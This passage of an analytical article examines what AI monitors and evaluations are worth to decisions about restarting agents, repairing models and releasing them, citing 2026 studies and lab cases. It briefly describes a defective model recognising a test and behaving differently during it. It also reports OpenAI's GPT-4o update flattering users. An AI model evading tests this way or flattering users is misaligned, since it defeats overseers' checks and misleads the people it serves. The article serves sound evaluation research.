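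$$\tfrac12\Big(E|\Delta| - E\big|E[\Delta\mid\text{summary}]\big|\Big).$$

Suppose two equally common logs have the same summary. Restarting raises the chance of success by 0.3 in one case and lowers it by 0.1 in the other. An operator with the full logs restarts only in the first case and gains 0.15 on average. With the summary, the operator restarts in both and gains 0.10. If restarting had helped in both cases, the operator would have gained as much with the summary as with the full logs.

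This is Blackwell's comparison for two actions, restarting a run or not, with the summary as a garbling of the log. It gives a test for the compressed logs that long-running agents keep to save space. A compressed log can leave out almost everything and remain as useful as the full log for this decision, provided that it separates the runs that call for a restart from those that don't. A log that is nearly complete but omits the line about a missing password may be a poor guide.

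Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, measured the loss from using a failure score. They replayed an agent's run on ALFWorld up to some point, then tried each of three actions from there: let the agent continue, hand over to an expert, or quit. They trained monitors on the results and calculated each one's regret, the average payoff it lost compared with the best of the three actions in hindsight. The monitors used the same information and learning method, and differed in what they learned to predict:

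| What the monitor learned to predict | Regret |
|---|---|
| Whether the run fails if it continues | 0.513 |
| Payoff from continuing | 0.451 |
| Payoff from the handover minus payoff from continuing | 0.152 |
| Payoff from the handover | 0.094 |
| Payoffs from both | 0.069 |

The first four monitors each produced one number and used two thresholds to choose an action, while the last needed a rule for two numbers. Predicting the payoff from the handover worked better than predicting its advantage over continuing, probably because you can't tell from the advantage when quitting is best.

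When the failure score was above 0.7, a handover was the best response in 46% of cases and quitting was best in 48%. No threshold could separate the two kinds of case, because they were mixed along the whole scale. Recalibration can't help, since it changes the scores without changing their order. In one test, it cut the calibration error of the agent's confidence score from 0.463 to 0.006 but left the regret unchanged.

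The expert in these experiments was ideal, so the team also tested live handovers to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 300 new tasks. A controller that used a failure score handed over 48% of the tasks and had a success rate of 37%. A controller trained on the results of the different actions handed over 35% and had a success rate of 45%. Handing over every task gave a success rate of 40%.

The second controller was clearly better, but it could also quit at a different point, and the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from that. On the study's payoff scale, where a failure loses as much as a success gains, the second controller beat quitting every task immediately by only 0.03.

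The advantage was much smaller elsewhere. Regret fell by 0.076 on a set of simulated science tasks, by 0.029 on school mathematics problems, and by an amount indistinguishable from zero on HotPotQA. For the last two, the only available response was to have the model check its own answer. By contrast, when a response always works, the operator needs to know only the probability of failure.

### Keeping probabilities separate from costs

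A monitor that predicts payoffs goes out of date when the costs change. If a monitor predicts the probability of failure instead, the operator can keep using that probability and just move the threshold, but only if the costs haven't already influenced the probability.

In *When Policies Change Probabilities*, Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI code reviewers change their estimate of the probability that a patch will fail when the losses from errors change. They collected 15,792 responses from four AI systems about 720 patches, half of which had passed their tests. In the main comparison, each system saw the same patch and evidence twice, and each time gave a failure probability and a decision. One prompt assigned equal losses to accepting a bad patch and rejecting a good one. The other made the loss from accepting a bad patch ten times as large, which lowers the failure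 probability above which a reviewer should reject from 1/2 to 1/11.

The stated probability of failure should have stayed the same, but it changed by an average of 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points, depending on the system. Much of this was ordinary variation between answers to the same prompt. The change exceeded that variation by 2 to 7 points, and for one of the four systems, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the excess could have been chance. Three of the systems gave lower probabilities of failure on average when the loss from accepting a bad patch was larger, which made them more likely to accept.

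At the 10:1 costs, the four systems' decisions lost between 1.4 and 3.7 units per pair of patches, while rejecting every patch would have lost 1. The team then applied the 1/11 threshold to the probabilities that the same systems had given under equal costs. The loss fell to between 1.00 and 1.13, mainly because the systems now accepted almost no patches.

In another version, the AI reviewer never saw the costs. It gave only a probability, which a program combined with a second model's score before applying the threshold. With equal costs, this version accepted 58% to 68% of patches and lost 0.69 to 0.85 per pair. With costs at 10:1, it rejected every patch.

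Keeping costs out of the prompt therefore prevented bad approvals but didn't make any good ones possible. With half the patches faulty, accepting one at a 10:1 cost ratio requires evidence at least ten times as likely for a good patch as for a bad one, and these systems couldn't provide it. The even split is also artificial, so the losses would differ in practice. The prompts changed the costs and the stated threshold together, so the results can't show which of them changed the probabilities.

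### The case for measuring accuracy

Calculating G still requires the error rates τ and φ. For a given task, G rises with τ and falls with φ whatever the values of p and q. So a monitor that catches more failures than another and raises fewer false alarms is at least as good for any clean restart. A team can choose between two such monitors before it knows how well restarts work, but it can't yet tell whether to use either.

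Error rates can also stay similar when the agent or the response changes. Wang and colleagues trained a monitor on runs by one model and used it on three others. The monitor caught 31% of the original model's failures and 23% to 35% of the others', with a target of false alarms on 5% of successful runs. Stopping those runs saved 15% to 20% of all tokens across the four models.

The effect of a response is harder to transfer from one model to another. Jain and Vedam ran two models on seven programming issues and simulated a rule that restarts any run still unfinished after 16 calls to the model. The rule raised the success rate of GPT-5.6 Luna from 82.9% to 85.1%, but cut that of DeepSeek V4 Flash, which needed more calls, from 68.6% to 26.3%.

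Luna's entire gain of 2.29 points came from replacing a single run with another attempt at the same issue. Four of the five runs on that issue finished quickly, while the fifth was still going at call 16 and later failed. The rule gained nothing on 12 other issues, because the runs either finished before call 16 or almost never succeeded.

Jain and Vedam collected 194 runs and audited 130 of them to see whether the evidence favoured restarting or continuing at six points in a run. They calculated confidence intervals for p and q, and reached a verdict only if the two intervals didn't overlap. The intervals were wide enough to keep the chance of any wrong verdict across the whole audit below 5%. None of the 103 comparisons with a run still in progress produced a verdict.

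With five runs of each model on each issue, the intervals were bound to overlap. Even if every continued run had failed and every fresh run had succeeded, they would have been 0 to 0.85 and 0.15 to 1. Separating them would have required at least 14 runs of each kind. The zero therefore reflects the sample size and the strict rule, and is not evidence that restarts don't matter. The audit also covered only selected issues from one software project, and used elapsed calls instead of a trained monitor.

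The strongest practical reason for relying on accuracy is that ordinary logs are enough to measure it. Measuring the value of responding also requires knowing what would have happened after a different action, and logs only record what happened after the action taken. Zhang and colleagues found that trying the alternatives roughly doubled the resources needed to collect data, but running only a quarter of the extra trials, chosen from the most uncertain cases, kept 92% of the benefit. Their method requires an environment that can return to an earlier state, which isn't possible once an agent has sent an email or made a payment.

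A randomised trial can estimate G without replays. The operator responds to a random half of the alarms and lets the other runs continue. The estimate is the difference in success rates between the two halves, multiplied by the share of runs that set off an alarm. In Wang and colleagues' test, alarms stopped 39% of runs, so the overall gain of 5.2 points was about 13 points per stopped run. A trial would need about 215 alarms in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

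## Evaluations of AI systems: what a test result is worth to a release or repair decision

Developers also test whole AI systems before release and often for months afterwards. The result of an evaluation can decide whether developers release a system, whereas an alarm affects only a single run. The result is the signal, and the possible actions are to release the system, repair it first or hold it back.

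### A release gate

Suppose the developer of the patch-writing agent has a new version ready. One in ten past versions had a serious defect, so the prior probability of a defect is 0.1. Releasing a defective version loses 10 (say, in millions of dollars). Repairing a version before release loses 2 through delay and engineering time, and we assume at first that a repair always removes the defect. Compared with releasing at once, repairing gains 8 if the version is defective and loses 2 if it is sound. Repairing is therefore better only if the probability of a defect is above a threshold of 0.2. The prior is below that threshold, so without a test the developer releases.

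Suppose 10% of versions are defective, and 90% of defective versions and 15% of sound ones fail a safety test. A failure raises the probability of a defect from 0.1 to 0.09/0.225, or 0.4, so the developer repairs the version. Repairing a defective version reduces the expected loss by 8, while repairing a sound one adds 2. The test is therefore worth 0.09 × 8 − 0.135 × 2 = 0.45 per version, compared with 0.8 for perfect information.

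If the company has promised a launch date and will ship whatever the result, the test is worth nothing to the release decision, however accurate it is. The company could restore the test's value by agreeing to move the date. That would not help if defective and sound versions fail equally often, perhaps because a defective model can recognise the test and behaves differently during it. A failure then leaves the probability of a defect at 10%, so the test is worth nothing for any decision that depends on the defect, whatever the payoffs.

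A weak test can do harm if the developer must follow a fixed rule in responding to it. Suppose 30% of defective versions and 15% of sound ones fail the test. A failure raises the probability of a defect only to 0.18, so the developer should still release the version. If company policy requires a repair after every failure, expected loss is 0.03 higher per version than without testing.

The test's value also depends on how well repairs work. If a repair removes a defect with probability k, the original test is worth 0.9k − 0.45, which falls to zero when only half of repairs succeed. The developer might also be able to shelve the new version and keep the old one, losing 3 in forgone improvements but avoiding the defect for certain. If fewer than 75% of repairs succeed, shelving is better than repairing after a failed test, and the test is worth 0.225 whatever the exact success rate.

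### Repairs that depend on the finding

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, model a firm that keeps evaluating an agent after release. The agent's reliability changes from week to week, partly through repairs and partly for reasons the firm can't identify from its records. The firm can pay reviewers to score a batch of the agent's sessions, then direct repairs at whichever kind of failure looks worst.

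Their first result extends the case of the fixed launch date. If the firm can't make repairs, or has fixed its repair schedule in advance, evaluation is worth nothing and the firm loses whatever it spends on it. A firm therefore can't judge its evaluation budget separately from its repair budget.

More repair capacity doesn't always make evaluation more valuable. For example, say a system has exactly one of two equally likely faults, and the firm will lose 10 unless engineers repair it. Each repair costs 1. Without an evaluation, the engineers have to guess which fault to repair, or repair both.

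| Repairs the team can make | Net gain without evaluation | Net gain with evaluation | Value of evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Two | 8 | 9 | 1 |

Knowing which of two repairs is needed is worth a lot to a team that can make only one, but if the team can make both, the information saves only the cost of the unnecessary repair. As with other added options, being able to make both raises the expected payoff but lowers the value of information.

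Zhang and Esposito say that evaluation is worth less to a firm with ample capacity than to one that must choose between repairs. That holds in their example because repairs are cheap. If each repair cost 6, a team without an evaluation would make none, because a guessed repair would gain only 5 on average. The evaluation would then be worth 4 whether the team could make one repair or two.

### How often to evaluate

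Between batches, the firm becomes less sure how reliable the agent is. Let ω be the variance that unexplained changes add each week, and S the variance of the firm's estimate just after a batch. After h weeks the variance has risen to S + ωh, so its average over the interval is S + ωh/2. Zhang and Esposito assume quadratic loss, under which the expected loss per week is a constant κ times this variance. If a batch costs c, the average weekly cost is

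$$\frac{c}{h}+\kappa\left(S+\frac{\omega h}{2}\right).$$

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. If each batch is large enough for its sampling error to be small compared with the changes between batches, S hardly depends on h, and the cost is lowest at

$$h^*=\sqrt{\frac{2c}{\kappa\,\omega}}.$$

Because of the square root, an agent whose reliability drifts four times as fast needs evaluating only twice as often. The formula assumes that engineers can repair any fault found. A firm with a long queue of unrepaired faults would gain less from each batch than the formula implies.

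### Five months of scores for an interviewing agent

Zhang and Esposito apply the model to Zara, an agent that interviews job candidates by voice and video for the recruiting firm micro1. From March to August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews against a nine-part checklist, in 14 batches about two weeks apart.

The scores depended heavily on the reviewer. One reviewer scored every batch, and a second joined in late May and scored about half of each later batch. In the batches that both scored, the second reviewer's scores averaged 0.79 standard deviations lower. As a result, the raw average rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month, while the average adjusted for the reviewers rose by 0.102. A manager who looked only at the raw scores could have concluded that months of engineering had produced no improvement.

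The two reviewers disagreed strongly about delays in the agent's responses but agreed about frozen video, and the one who gave lower scores also reported fewer critical failures. Subtracting one constant from the lenient reviewer's scores therefore wouldn't have made the two sets of scores comparable. A firm that repaired whatever scored worst might have repaired the wrong thing after the second reviewer joined. Adjusting for the difference between reviewers is possible only because both scored interviews from the same batches.

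Old scores also became a poor guide to the current agent. In a typical week between releases of new code, the adjusted score moved by an estimated 0.086 standard deviations, while the largest change around any release was 0.20. After about five weeks without a new batch, the firm's uncertainty would be as large as that 0.20 change, so it could no longer tell whether another change of that size had happened.

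The five-week figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1 to 21 weeks. Much of the change in scores came in a single jump around 1 June, which no recorded release explains. If the model allows for that jump separately, the remaining scores are consistent with no drift between releases. The agent may have changed suddenly a few times, in which case an old score could mislead the firm after a week or remain accurate for months.

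Zhang and Esposito don't calculate the best interval, because they don't know how much the firm loses by misjudging the agent. But their formula can be used to find how large that loss must be for a given interval to be best. Reviewers' pay came to $7,806 a month, or about $3,600 per fortnightly batch. At the estimated rate of drift, a fortnight is the best interval if misjudging the agent's reliability by 0.1 standard deviations costs the firm about $2,400 a week. If it costs a quarter of that, the best interval is about four weeks.

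### Did the findings change anything?

New findings arrived every two weeks, but the firm changed the production system only three times in five months. Zhang and Esposito see this as a sign that repairs were scarcer than information, but they add that saving up changes for a few large releases would produce the same pattern.

The timing of the engineers' work doesn't show whether they responded to the findings. Of 27 groups of code changes, 63% fell within a week of the date a reviewer signed off scores, compared with 67% expected by chance. But even if every change had followed a finding within three weeks, this kind of test would have detected the pattern only 37% of the time.

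The most promising episode involved a version the firm was testing before release. One reviewer's overall rating fell from 8.5 out of 10 in the spring to 3.9 in early summer, around the time engineers were changing how the agent reconnected dropped calls. The problem never reached production. Nobody recorded whether the engineers withdrew the change because of the ratings or their own tests. The checklist scores barely moved, so a firm that had dropped the overall rating as too subjective would have seen almost no sign of trouble.

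The study does not identify the causal effect of evaluating the agent, because the firm evaluated it throughout and there was no similar agent without evaluations to compare it with. Support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues. This supports the finding that the agent improved, but the evaluations may not have been the reason.

Zhang and Esposito instead ask what share of the reduction in interview tickets the evaluations must have caused to cover their cost. In September the firm received 428 fewer interview tickets than it would have at May's ratio to technical tickets. At a handling cost of $100 per ticket, the evaluations cover the reviewers' pay if they caused at least 18% of that reduction. This estimate leaves out the engineers' time and uses a favourable month, since the average reduction since June was much smaller. Zhang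 and Esposito recommend that firms measure the effect properly by recording which finding led to each change and varying the amount of evaluation over time.

### Naming the decision before the test

A firm could begin that record before it runs a test. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) drew up a reporting checklist after reviewing 52 papers on how to evaluate AI. One item is to state which decisions the results will inform and which outcomes would trigger specific actions, such as shipping, redesign or closer monitoring. Another is to set thresholds and decision rules before the test.

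Writing down the right response to each test result can reveal that a test isn't worth running for the decision at hand. A developer who did this for the weak test in the release gate would find that the right response to either result was to release the version. The developer could then look for a better test or use this one for another purpose.

The public record often contains too little information for outsiders to make such a calculation. Reuel and colleagues examined about 102,000 published results, which covered roughly 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. At least one basic detail needed to rerun the test was missing for 96.5% of these combinations. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Someone deciding whether to use a system needs to know how often an unsuitable one would get the same score. That is hard to find out if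 nobody can repeat the test.

A draft framework that the US standards institute, NIST (2026), issued for comment in August also starts from the user's purpose. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a method for building tests around an organisation's own objectives instead of using one-size-fits-all tests.

Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues argue in *From More to Better* (2026) that every evaluation should have a clear role in decisions, though not necessarily in the decision to launch. Engineers can use a test of one debugging task to find a weakness to repair in a coding agent. Whether the weakness should also block a launch depends on how often users would run into it and how serious the consequences would be.

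### Declaring the losses from a judge's errors

Language models now score many evaluations, so their mistakes affect what a test result means. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) audited models that judge which of two answers is better, using 102 items from a public benchmark. In some cases the two answers were identical, so the correct verdict was a tie. In others, the benchmark marked one answer as better.

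They ask anyone choosing a judge to state the loss from each kind of error. A judge can err by preferring one of two identical answers, choosing the worse of two different ones, declaring a tie when one is better, or giving output that the software can't read. Two of the judges never preferred one of two identical answers, but their rates of the other errors varied with their instructions. The table shows their verdicts on 204 comparisons of different answers.

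| Judge and instructions | Correct | Tie | Wrong | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, neutral | 168 | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, strict | 120 | 67 | 16 | 1 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, neutral | 178 | 3 | 23 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, strict | 162 | 14 | 28 | 0 |

Both judges were more accurate with the neutral instructions. But if a wrong choice or an unreadable answer loses 1, the strict instructions are better for Qwen2.5-32B as long as a tie loses less than about 0.27. They might suit a team that passes ties to a person, but not one whose software must always pick a winner. For Qwen3.6-35B, the strict instructions led to more ties and more wrong choices, so on these figures the neutral ones are better whatever the losses.

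An overall rate can also hide errors on the tasks a user cares about. On another 485 items, a different judge met the audit's standard overall under the strict instructions. But in the part that tested whether answers followed precise instructions, the judge agreed with the benchmark in only 38% of comparisons.

The case for declaring losses rests on arithmetic like this, because Usami and colleagues haven't shown that their audit improves decisions in practice. They also chose the range of losses for their illustration after seeing the results.

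### Release decisions at two laboratories

In 2026, test results led Anthropic to restrict the release of Claude Mythos Preview. In testing, the model could find and exploit previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The company concluded that attackers could use the same abilities if everyone had access, so it gave the model to a small number of partners, mainly for cyber defence. No rule had fixed this response in advance, and Anthropic states that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks, did not require it.

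Earlier versions of that policy tied findings to actions in advance by linking capability thresholds to required sets of protections. The company used evaluations mainly to show whether each new model was above or below a threshold, and therefore which protections it needed, though interpreting the results still took judgment. Since February 2026 the policy has put more weight on an overall assessment of risk, though the company must still say whether a model has crossed the thresholds.

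A fixed trigger makes it harder for a developer to explain away an unwelcome result, but it works only while the tests can still separate models above the threshold from those below it. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview reached the top of many of its most objective tests. Once every new model does so, a top score no longer helps distinguish them. The company says it now relies more on trends in performance and reports from its own staff, which it considers less certain.

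At OpenAI, too, only some tests could block a launch. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and validate their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI used tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress, and it had no prelaunch test specifically for sycophancy.

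The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests and in a small trial with users, but neither could show that the model had become sycophantic. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed this against the good results and launched the update anyway, then began to withdraw it three days after the rollout finished. The company later called the launch a mistake and promised to block future launches over behaviour problems, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the metrics look good.

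How much weight such warnings deserve depends on how often testers feel the same unease about harmless updates. One bad launch doesn't show this, and OpenAI gives no figure. With the release gate's prior and payoffs, a warning would justify a repair only if it were more than 2.25 times as likely for a defective version as for a sound one. The required ratio would be higher if the company could reverse the defect within days at little loss.

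### Evaluations without a release decision

A test that can't change the release decision still has value if it can change another decision, such as which ideas a team tries next. A developer who counted only the release decision would therefore drop some useful tests. Chou and colleagues describe experiments that companies run only to learn, with no intention of launching the tested feature whatever the result. Netflix runs some of these experiments to check its models of how users behave.

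Evaluations also serve public accountability, which was part of the most common aim among the recommendations that Reuel and colleagues reviewed. Even if a developer will release a system whatever the result, publishing that result can lead a customer to choose another product or a regulator to ask questions. NIST, for example, expects good evaluation practice to inform decisions about which AI systems to buy. Those choices largely benefit people other than the developer, so the developer's own calculation will understate the value of publishing.

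The prospect of publication may also make a developer build the system more carefully, which would lower the probability of a defect before any test takes place. The value of a signal is calculated from a fixed prior, so it doesn't include this benefit.

No one knows in advance every decision that a test result might inform. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that information about failures and operating conditions may be impossible to recover later if nobody collected it from the start. This is a reason to keep the detailed results as well as the verdict, which is a garbling of them. Suppose storing the details costs 0.01 per version and a later decision has a 5% chance of needing them. Storage is then worthwhile if the details would add more than 0.2 to the expected payoff of that decision.

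Possible future uses can't justify every test, because one can imagine them for almost any test. Chou and colleagues warn that each additional evaluation makes the overall results harder to interpret. Some of them want better systems for running and inspecting many evaluations, while others would first measure how closely each evaluation relates to long-term goals such as keeping users.
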